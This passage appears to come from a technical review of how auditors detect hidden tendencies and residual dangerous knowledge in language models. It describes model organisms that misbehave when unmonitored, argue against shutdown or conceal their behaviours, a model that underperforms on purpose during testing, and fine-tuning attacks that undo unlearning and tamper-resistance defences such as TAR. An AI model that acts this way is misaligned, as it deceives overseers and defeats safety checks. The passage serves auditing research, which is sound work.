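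These correlations are weaker evidence than they would be from 65 independent models, because all the models came from the same original and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs. The predictions also did not carry over well to a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor who wants to know about several dangerous abilities probably has to run the fine-tuning test for each.

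### Looking for a tendency

Tendencies need a different test. Almost any chatbot can flatter a user when asked, and will do so regularly after enough training on flattery, so showing that fine-tuning can produce the behaviour reveals little about the model's existing tendencies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) instead compares how easily different models learn the behaviour. If a model already has the tendency in some situations that the auditor hasn't found, a small change may be enough to extend it to others.

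The auditor starts by writing a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without whatever might trigger it. The next step is to train the model on these examples while updating only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters, usually those in a LoRA adapter. Training typically lasts 100 steps, and every 10 steps another AI model scores how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new prompts. The auditor repeats this for several fractions, including 100%, and divides each score by the score from full training:

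$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p},\, D)}{e(M_{T,1},\, D)}$$

*M<sub>T,p</sub>* is the model after *T* steps of training a fraction *p* of its parameters, *D* is the set of examples, and *e* is the score for the behaviour. Dividing by the full-training score adjusts for behaviours that are hard to learn under any conditions. The auditor then repeats the procedure on a control, either a similar model believed not to have the tendency or the same model trained on examples of an unrelated behaviour.

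Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 when fine-tuning can change 10% of its parameters and 80 when it can change all of them, while a control model scores 6 and 75. The ratios of the first score to the second are 0.5 and 0.08, so the first model learned far more of the behaviour from the same limited change. The difference would not show after full training, where the raw scores are nearly equal, or after training too small a fraction of the parameters, where neither model learns anything. In most of the experiments, the useful range was 3% to 25%.

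One weakness is that the ratio doesn't subtract the score before training. A model that starts at 20 and reaches 80 after full training has a ratio of 0.25 before any training, so an auditor should check the starting scores too. Kane and colleagues keep these low in most of their tests by choosing behaviours the models rarely show at first.

### Planted tendencies

The first tests used five organisms based on Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved only when its standing instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. For example, when a user who hadn't exercised in 12 years mentioned running a marathon the next month and asked which hotel to book, one organism recommended a hotel and ignored the danger. The other four endorsed faulty reasoning, favoured short-term temptations, argued against shutting down AI systems, or left long tasks unfinished. Each of the five had a control that was trained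 with the same instructions but always behaved well.

Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls, but these methods mostly tried to make a model admit to or describe its behaviour. An auditor who told the models that nobody was checking, and then gave them ordinary tasks, might have caught all five organisms.

When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every organism showed its planted behaviour more strongly than its control did. They then trained each organism on examples of all five behaviours, without controls. Four organisms learned their own behaviour almost as well as with full training, but not the other four behaviours. The limited training hardly ever taught the fifth behaviour, leaving tasks unfinished, even to the organism that already had it. The researchers suspect that the task's form was the problem, because it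 involved working through a list while the other behaviours appeared in ordinary prose. An auditor with no control model could easily have missed this behaviour at 5%. In the comparison with a control, the gap was already present at 5% but was largest when 10% to 50% of the parameters could change.

These examples matched the planted behaviour more closely than an auditor could expect in practice. A second set of tests therefore used models that other researchers had built for comparing auditing methods. *AuditBench* (2026) describes these models, which were trained not to admit their hidden behaviours because a model that readily admits its behaviour is too easy to catch and poorly represents one that conceals something. Kane and colleagues trained seven of them on 200 examples of behaviours that were related to the planted ones but different.

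| Planted behaviour | Behaviour in the test examples |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about specific AI laws | Urging rapid deployment of AI and dismissing safety reviews |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Changing meat dishes to vegan ones without being asked |
| Giving Anthropic researchers only praise | Endorsing proposals that the evidence contradicts |
| Inventing sources on AI safety | Adding a wrong author to a real paper |
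| Encouraging emotional attachment to the assistant | Claiming a personal bond with the user |
| Defending the dignity of objects | Asserting duties towards old laptops |
| Presenting hard-coded answers as a working program | Recommending a forbidden archive of answers |

All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters were trainable. An auditor may therefore not need to guess a tendency exactly, though nobody has measured how close the guess has to be.

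The result of seven out of seven isn't a detection rate, because Kane and colleagues had screened 13 models and, by rules set in advance, kept only those that showed their behaviour clearly when triggered. The six they left out included models meant to flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour Russian interests. Weak and subtle tendencies like these are difficult for auditors to find by other means, and the study doesn't test whether the method would find them. The control also leaves some doubt, because Qwen3-14B had not been through the extra training that gave the seven models their behaviours, and that training might have made them easier to change in general. Using another *AuditBench* model with a different planted behaviour as the control would help to rule this out.

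### Tendencies that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tested two models whose tendencies had arisen in ordinary development. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if in emotional distress after several turns of an unsuccessful conversation. The researchers trained it on 450 distressed answers to puzzles and compared it with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which don't show this tendency. When they trained only 15% to 25% of the LoRA parameters, Gemma expressed about as much distress as after full training, but the other two models did not.

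A second comparison used only Gemma and varied the behaviour. Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. The fraction Gemma needed to learn to express distress differed between the two comparisons, which is another reason to test a range of fractions.

The other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Other researchers had discovered this with a large automated search for prompts. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, so Kane and colleagues used those two behaviours as controls. At 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for both controls.

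The gap is very clear, but it may not come entirely from a hidden tendency. Developers train chatbots hard against abusing users and encouraging drug use, which could make these behaviours difficult to learn. Claiming to have run code is also much closer than either behaviour to what a coding assistant normally writes. The controls in the Gemma experiment are better on the first point, since developers have no particular reason to train a model not to mention birds.

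Quick learning, like a low excess description length, may mean only that the model already had most of the parts of a behaviour. Kane and colleagues don't report how often the method would flag a harmless model or miss a real tendency. They also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, where the auditor wouldn't know which models had hidden tendencies. The game with Cedar and Oak suggests that the results of such a comparison could be much less favourable than those of tests on known organisms.

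The main practical difficulty is that the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first and write examples of it. Each run on the models in the Gemma experiment took about an hour on specialised chips, so testing seven fractions on a model and two controls would take about 21 hours for each suspected behaviour, without repeats. The auditor also needs to control which parameters change, and a company that keeps its weights private would have to build that option into its fine-tuning service. The method doesn't identify the trigger, so after a positive result the auditor still has to find out when the behaviour occurs in normal use.

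## Signs of remaining knowledge that can be read without retraining

Fine-tuning tests are slow, and an auditor has to repeat them for every suspected ability and every new version of a model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), the shortest relearning test took about 30 minutes on a model with 1 billion parameters and more than an hour on one with 14 billion. Calculating a score meant to predict the test's result took 25 seconds on the smaller model and about 4 minutes on the larger one. With a score like this, a developer could check hundreds of saved versions and fine-tune only the doubtful ones.

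Some of these signs can be read from the unlearned model's activations alone. Others require comparing the unlearned model with the original, so an outside auditor can use them only if the developer provides both models.

### Probes

A linear probe, the kind of classifier that Jain and colleagues used to read off letter counts, turns a model's activations *h* at one layer into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

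The researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. With *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, activations of (3, 1) give 0.88 and activations of (1, 3) give 0.12.

A probe trained on one memorised text and one control can succeed just by recognising the words. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, therefore tested probes on texts that they had left out of the training. They collected passages that a model can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that it can't recite. They trained the probe on all the pairs but one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. Two sets of unmemorised paraphrases also differ in ways a probe can pick up, so they ran the same procedure on those and subtracted the result:

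$$g = \text{accuracy}(\text{memorised vs paraphrase}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase})$$

Averaged over layers, this gap was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. Part of the gap does not come from memory. On a slightly smaller set of texts, a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. But in the last layer, the gap was −0.04 with random weights and 0.24 after training, so late layers give better evidence of memory.

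To test how unlearning affects the probe, Rupa and Andy trained a toy network to recite one secret sentence. Four of five published unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but all five left the probe's accuracy at 1.000. Rupa and Andy also edited part of a single attention head, which cut the secret's probability to about 1 in 290,000. The probe still scored 1.000, and one step of training on the secret brought the secret back.

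This is weaker evidence for the probe than it seems. The network had memorised only one sentence, so there was no other memorised text to test the probe on, and Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe was bound to score perfectly. By the same count, the unedited network needed two steps even though it could already recite the secret, so differences of a step or two mean little. The secret returned immediately with one kind of training data but did not return within 50 steps of training on other text, although the same perfect probe score preceded both.

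A network that had memorised nine secrets gave a better test. The researchers trained it to imitate a network that had never memorised them, until it no longer recited the secrets and predicted other text equally well. The probe's best score was 0.922 on the imitating network and 0.661 on the one it imitated. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also retained more knowledge than its outputs showed.

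On Pythia-70M, probe accuracy in the last layer was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 after each of four unlearning methods. But this test used so few texts that even probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.929 at their best layer about one time in twenty. An auditor should compare a probe's score with the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels for the same texts.

### Clean probes on models that still know

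A probe may pick up something that the model doesn't need for the task. Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe read from the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where *ŵ* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The gap in that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model went on reciting the texts, and the average probability of each token fell by at most about 11%. The signal that the probe found was mostly not what produced the recitation. An auditor who relied on this probe could also have cleared a model that still recited everything.

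A probe can also miss knowledge that the model acquired in a different way from the probe's training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new string almost perfectly. A probe trained on passages from pretraining scored 0.500 on the new string, the same as guessing, at six of the seven depths tested. This is another reason for caution about unlearning experiments on newly taught facts.

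### Reading the layers as words

At its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix, *W<sub>U</sub>*, to the activations of an earlier layer ℓ:

$$z_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell$$

Suppose the row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1). Activations of (3, 1) then score 3 for Paris and 1 for Rome, so the lens outputs "Paris". If unlearning swaps the activations to (1, 3), the lens outputs "Rome", but no information has been lost, since swapping them back would restore the answer.

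Newer lenses must first be trained to translate each layer. *TULIP* (2026), which uses a lens to choose the layer at which to unlearn each input, reports training times of 0.06 GPU hours for the tuned lens and 14.17 for the Jacobian lens. The plain logit lens needs no training and was the most accurate of the three for choosing the layer.

Some researchers treat it as proof of removal when the lens recovers little of the targeted knowledge. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after unlearning at two chosen layers, the lens recovered only 1.50% of the forgotten material in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and concludes that the knowledge was gone from the model's internal representations.

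Experiments by Dang and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. They used the logit lens to read answers to the WMDP biology questions from a model unlearned with a random vector. Accuracy was 26.8% at the last layer, close to guessing, and no better at earlier layers. Yet fine-tuning this same model on five texts brought its accuracy back to 59.0%. As in the example with Paris and Rome, unlearning had changed the form of the activations, and the lens could read only the original form. The lens did find answers at the middle layers of other models, which the researchers had unlearned by removing a component of the activations. The logit lens can therefore provide good evidence that knowledge remains, but only poor evidence that it has gone.

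More flexible methods of reading activations can find more remaining knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a separate decoder for each layer to write out the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. In tests that included WMDP and the invented authors in TOFU, the answers usually remained readable, and unlearning had mainly stopped the later part of the model from responding to them. But a decoder can learn answers during training. To rule this out, an auditor could test it on facts unrelated to those it was trained on, as Deeb and Roger did with fine-tuning, or train the same decoder on a reference model.

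Some evidence suggests that these readings predict recovery. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more identifiable information left in their activations were more vulnerable to attacks that restore knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested a layer-reading score called J-Access on 398 public models unlearned with eight methods. Models with higher scores recovered faster when fine-tuned, but the score didn't predict which items would come back. An auditor could use the score to decide which models to fine-tune first, but not to promise that a particular fact will stay forgotten.

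### How much unlearning changed

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare a model before and after unlearning. Their main measure, CoFi (Concept Fisher), starts from how sensitive the model's loss *L* on a collection of texts *C* is to each weight θ<sub>*i*</sub>:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

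The CoFi shift is the size of the change in these sensitivities, as a percentage of their original size:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

where θ′ is the unlearned model's weights. If two weights have sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 after it, the shift is 0.5/5, or 10%.

TRIAGE calculates the shift for the text to be forgotten, for neighbouring material the model should keep (such as general biology), and for Wikipedia text. The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B for biology and cybersecurity, and ran the same relearning test on 11 of the resulting models.

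| Effect of unlearning | Models | Shift on forget text | Shift on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but usable (includes RMU and NPO) | 5 | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Broken (includes gradient ascent) | 3 | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Across the 11 models, the shift on forget text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. The models that changed more therefore tended to recover more, whereas they would be expected to recover less if a large change meant thorough removal.

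Much of this correlation probably comes from the three nearly unchanged models, which had forgotten almost nothing and so had almost nothing to regain. The five usable models had similar shifts but regained very different amounts, so the shift is little help in choosing among them. Ataee and Triantafillou don't treat a large shift as proof of removal.

The shift on Wikipedia text is more useful. Gradient ascent would look very resistant from the relearning result alone, but its large shift on unrelated text shows that it had damaged the whole model. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal the same damage, so the shift serves as a second check. None of the 11 was a clear example of a usable model that had lost the knowledge and resisted relearning, so the results show that TRIAGE can expose false resistance, but not yet that it can recognise real resistance.

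TRIAGE can also detect changes that test scores barely show. After unlearning with DPO, it measured a shift of 17.8% on the neighbouring material and 7.6% on the material to be forgotten, although accuracy on the neighbouring subjects had fallen by only 6.6%. The shift on the neighbouring material could be hidden damage or a harmless change, and an auditor would need further tests to tell which.

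### Which weights moved

A simpler comparison is the distance between the old and new weights, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Earlier researchers had argued that unlearned models farther from the original are harder to restore. Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights moved. Their score, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), starts by rating how much each weight matters for the forget set compared with the retain set:

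$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

*W<sub>ij</sub>* is the original weight, and *x<sub>j</sub><sup>f</sup>* and *x<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>* measure how active its input is on forget and retain text. If *D* is the list of squared changes to the weights, then

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

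For example, suppose two weights both equal 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on forget text as on retain text, and the second weight's input is four times as active on retain text as on forget text. Then 𝓕 is (4, 0.25) and 𝓡 is (0.25, 4). An edit that changes only the first weight by 1 has a FRAG of about 0.94. An edit that changes both weights by 1 is larger, but its FRAG is 0.

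The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. Fine-tuning on retain text therefore hardly changes weights whose inputs are inactive on that text, so an edit to those weights survives. This argument is weaker when the attacker has the forgotten material, because training on it makes the inputs active again.

Chen and colleagues tested the score against this stronger attack on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models. The less of a forgotten answer a model had to see before it could complete the rest, the higher its measured recovery. A good predictor of robustness should have a rank correlation with recovery close to −1. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Six of the models came from a pruning method that the researchers had built on the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

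The distance a model has moved can be misleading. When the researchers added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model, it moved almost as far as their pruned model had, and its score on cybersecurity questions did not rise after relearning. But the noise had barely lowered that score, so there was little to restore. FRAG, multiplied by 100, was 0.39 for the noisy model and 9.20 for the pruned one.

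FRAG mainly separates pruning from methods that change most of the weights slightly. Scores for the latter are tiny and can rank the methods in the wrong order. In the averages for both model sizes, RMU had the highest FRAG of these methods but also recovered the most. A high score also doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. After ten passes through the forget and retain data, one of the pruned models had a recovery score of 0.752, compared with 0.365 for a model that had never learned the forgotten material.

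### Training against the measure

These measures become less reliable once a developer trains a model to do well on them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* reports that training models to lower their J-Access scores worked, but that the models then recovered more of the forgotten knowledge when attacked.

Rupa and Andy found a related problem when they trained Pythia-70M to make memorised and control texts look alike to their probe. A new probe then put every held-out text in the wrong class. An auditor might take its accuracy of 0 for complete erasure, but reversing its answers would classify every text correctly. They therefore report the larger of the accuracy *a* and 1 − *a*. This figure can't fall below 0.5 and averages 0.656 for a useless probe tested on seven texts, so it too needs to be compared with results from shuffled labels.

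The training had constrained only the activations at the last token of each text, and a probe that averaged the activations over all the tokens still reached 0.955. An auditor who knows which measure the developer trained against can look for the knowledge in a different layer, at different tokens or with a different method, and should still fine-tune the model if none of these checks finds it.

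## What a failed attempt at revival proves

A failed attempt to revive an ability by fine-tuning proves much less than a successful one, which shows that other people with the same budget could revive it too. The best score the auditor measures is only a lower bound on residual capability, but a claim that the model is safe needs an upper bound. Establishing an upper bound takes an argument as well as a measurement.

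OpenAI made such an argument when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning with a web browser for biology and trained the model on practice hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a private model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached "High" either. These results contributed to the decision to release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other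 frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone such tests before its release.

The argument from a failed revival to safety has four premises:

1. The auditor tried at least as hard as the people who will modify the model.
2. The training rewarded the model for showing the ability.
3. If the ability was there to be found, the optimization would have found it.
4. The test tasks represent the dangerous ones.

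All four have to hold. An auditor who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66).

### What people can do to a model, and what it may do by itself

A failed revival can support a claim about what people could turn the model into, or about what the model might do in use when nobody has tampered with it. OpenAI's tests addressed the first kind of claim. The second kind matters to, for example, a company that gives an AI assistant access to its accounts. Nobody there will fine-tune the assistant to commit fraud, but a situation that wasn't tested may lead to behavior that the tests didn't show. An auditor who fine-tunes the assistant to commit fraud is using the training as a substitute for that unknown situation. If deliberate training can't produce competent fraud, then something like an unusual invoice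 probably won't either.

The two claims need different evidence. To set an upper limit on what people can do with the model, the auditor mainly has to compare labour, skill and equipment. To set one on what the model may do by itself, the auditor has to show that training would have overcome whatever keeps the ability hidden. A month of work by a strong team might establish the first limit but not the second, if the training never covered the situations in which the ability stays hidden.

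Successful training also means different things for the two claims. If fine-tuning teaches the assistant a kind of fraud it knew nothing about, the risk from people who can fine-tune it is real, but the result exaggerates what the assistant would have done without that training.

### Whether the auditor tried hard enough

Once a model's weights are public, an auditor has to match everyone who downloads them. A team of paid specialists will almost always outdo one amateur, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own training software, which few attackers could match. Even so, if each serious attempt has a 1% chance of reviving an ability, an auditor who makes 20 attempts will probably see none succeed (0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82), while 1,000 attempts by outsiders would almost certainly include a success. One success may be enough to make the ability widely available, because people share the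 models they modify.

The usual reply is that outsiders' attempts are far from independent, because most people reuse published methods that the auditor can also run. This reply works well for lone attackers, and it makes the premise reasonable on the day of the test. It is weaker for a well-funded group that keeps its methods secret.

Researchers who test their own defences have often not tried hard enough to break them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report safeguards surviving thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested such safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and compared their attacks with those in all the earlier studies they knew of on open-weight models above 1 billion parameters. They concluded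 that their models seemed to resist more fine-tuning than anyone had tested before. They call the comparison rough because data, batch sizes and learning rates differ between studies, and a short run with good settings can achieve more than a long one with bad settings.

### Whether the training rewarded the ability

Fine-tuning on written solutions trains a model to imitate their authors, so weak solutions often failed to fully unlock the password-locked models. Even expert solutions can hold a model back if it would do better with a method no person would use, such as trying hundreds of versions of a program and keeping the best.

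Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding results, but somebody has to recognise a good result. A marker who can't tell a brilliant plan from a mediocre one will reward both equally, so training won't favour the brilliant one. This is less of a problem in hacking, where a program can check whether the break-in worked, than in biology, where the check may need a laboratory. People can also spend a week marking what a model wrote in five minutes, so the problem should become serious only when models are much more capable than their markers.

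The model must also underperform during the training, or there will be nothing to correct. If an auditor trains on 10 hacking tasks and tests on another 10, and the model holds back on only one of the 20, that task will be in the test set half the time. The model then won't be trained on it directly, and its failure will look like ordinary difficulty. Rare underperformance also barely raises the average training loss. If the model holds back on one training task in 1,000, and this adds 2 bits to the loss on that task, the average rises by 0.002 bits, which may be too little for the training to correct the underperformance.

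An auditor can reduce these risks by training on tasks very close to the dangerous ones. The training may then teach the ability as well as reveal it, which is acceptable when the claim is about what people can do to the model.

### Whether the optimization would have found it

Even with a perfect reward, the result depends on the settings of the training run. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. They took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned the fictional authors in TOFU and fine-tuned it for one pass through the forget and retain data, with the same learning rate each time. The table shows how easily the forgotten answers could be extracted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the RMU model's general performance.

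| Optimizer | Never learned | RMU | NPO | Chen and colleagues' pruning | General performance (RMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.581 |
| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.581 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.274 |
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.445 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.590 |

An auditor who used only SGD would have recovered no unlearned knowledge from any model. Adafactor ruined all the models, so their low scores show only that they could no longer answer much at all. Adagrad recovered a lot of unlearned knowledge from the RMU model and left its general performance intact. With AdamW, the three unlearned models looked equally robust, but Adagrad showed a more than fourfold difference between RMU and pruning.

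Part of the explanation is probably that the same learning rate means different things to different optimizers. SGD changes a weight by the learning rate η times the gradient *g*, while optimizers such as AdamW and Adagrad also divide by a measure of the weight's recent or past gradients:

$$\Delta w_{\text{SGD}} = -\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \Delta w_{\text{adaptive}} \approx -\eta\, \frac{g}{\sqrt{v}}$$

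where *v* is built up from squared gradients. With η at 0.0001 and a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the weight by 0.0000001 per step. AdamW moves it by about 0.0001, a thousand times as far. In Adagrad, *v* is the sum of all the squared gradients so far, so its steps shrink as training goes on, and by the hundredth step they are a tenth of their first size. SGD had hardly moved the model, and AdamW had moved it too violently.

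The results for AdamW at other learning rates fit this account. The RMU model scored 0.047 at a rate of 0.000005, 0.461 at twice that rate and 0.611 at four times. At higher rates the score fell to 0.358 and then to the 0.134 in the table, as the training increasingly damaged the model. Someone who tested only the lowest or highest of these rates would have reported that RMU resists relearning.

If a setting recovers little from every unlearned model, Chen and colleagues treat it as a failed attack and draw no conclusion about robustness. An auditor can apply the same rule by trying the fine-tuning on a password-locked model first. If it can't revive the ability there, its failure on the audited model is not evidence that the ability is absent.

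Another reason to expect optimization to work is that a rule such as "do badly on this kind of question" is simple, so a small change to the weights should be enough to remove it. This is why a few examples often unlock a model. The argument is weaker for abilities that develop only over a long task. If a model gets better at running a fraud over a month by learning from its own notes, training it on thousands of such months is impractical. A model might also resist training meant to reveal an ability.

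### A defence that passed 26 attacks

The history of tamper-resistant training shows how a careful test can still overstate what its failures prove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, the method that did best among the hardened models in *TamperBench*. It starts with a model that has already unlearned a subject, then repeatedly simulates an attack on it and adjusts the weights so that the attack would have failed. It minimises

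$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where θ is the current weights, *a*(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack *a*, and the two λs set the balance. The first loss is low if the attacked model still fails on the dangerous subject, and the second is low if the unattacked model still does well on everything else. Each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure 750 times.

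The choice of the first loss mattered a lot. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens worked better and kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

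They then tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. These are the average WMDP scores from the revised paper.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
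| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR did far better than any earlier method, but it lowered scores on other subjects by about 10.6 points. The defended models could still learn harmless material, since fine-tuning on economics raised the biosecurity model's economics score by 5 points and its WMDP score by only 2. TAR helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a refusal-trained model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests with TAR and 72.5% without it.

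Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that resistance varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulations. They thought later work could easily fix this, and they had evidence that training against a specific attack helps. One attack, which fine-tuned the model on ordinary text before biological text, brought the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After they added a short version of it to the simulations, the same attack reached only 29.7%. The first score also shows how badly the defence could do against an attack it had not been trained on. Some of the 26 attacks were in the test because they had broken earlier versions of the defence, so the final score partly measures how well the researchers had fixed weaknesses they already knew about.

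### What other testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on a public TAR model, using the original code and changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The first version of the TAR paper reported that two of these attacks recovered nothing and the third brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. With five seeds per attack, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

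Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a fault in their software, which had overridden the seeds they set. The test attacks had therefore used data orders that had already appeared in the simulations. After correcting this, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied between seeds at 1,000, the length of the attacks that Qi and colleagues reran. The revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the first version.

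A single failed run is very weak evidence when seeds matter this much. If *n* independent runs of the same attack all fail, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%, five failures still allow a rate of 45%, and it takes 59 to bring the bound below 5%. Even then, the bound applies only to the attack and settings tested. The problem also affects defences other than TAR. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports attacks on RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, with harmfulness scores of about 16, 44 and 37 for three seeds. Another defence, BECON, scored between 25 and 27, so RepNoise looked better with the first seed and worse with the other two.

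Small changes to the attacker's training also defeated TAR. Qi and colleagues found that in the failed attacks, the loss shot up during the first few steps because the gradients were enormous. They suspect that the oversized changes broke the model. A gentler start to the training removed most of the spike and reliably restored most of the biosecurity score. Tamirisa and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since attacked models that still did badly on the dangerous subject had become bad at other subjects too. As with Adafactor, the attack failed because it broke the model, so its failure is little evidence about whether the knowledge was still there.

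Fine-tuning the TAR model on the retain set, which was supposed to contain none of the unlearned material, also recovered most of the score, so at least much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about calling such methods "unlearning".

They also object to averaging over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first version's biosecurity test, 20 were variants of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If two attacks reach 60% and the other 26 stay at 25%, the average is 27.5%, which makes the defence look almost completely successful. An attacker needs only the best attack, so the auditor should report the highest score as well as the average.

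Later evaluations have been mixed. In *TamperBench*, a search over settings defeated every model, including one trained with TAR. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, weakened a refusal version of TAR without fine-tuning. Its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 5% to 26%, a smaller rise than that of a rival defence, which went from 2% to 73%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can often get what they want by easier means. TAR may still make some attacks harder, but the many failed attacks on it did not establish the upper bound they seemed to.

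### Whether the test tasks represent the dangerous ones

Researchers measured most of these results with multiple-choice questions, and answering those is different from making a weapon. A failed test rules out a dangerous task only if the task requires everything the test does. A model that can't name the next step in a procedure probably can't guide a novice through all of it. But a model that can't plan a whole procedure alone might still help a trained chemist with the one step she can't do, so failing a harder test may be less reassuring.

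A model's score also depends on how the questions are asked. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions when testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format, it replied in sentences, and its accuracy rose above 45% with no change to the weights. This is weak evidence that the model still knew the biology, since always choosing the longest option does about as well, but it shows that the original score had measured a failure to produce a letter in the expected place. A later version of the model fixed this weakness but was too cautious about harmless biology.

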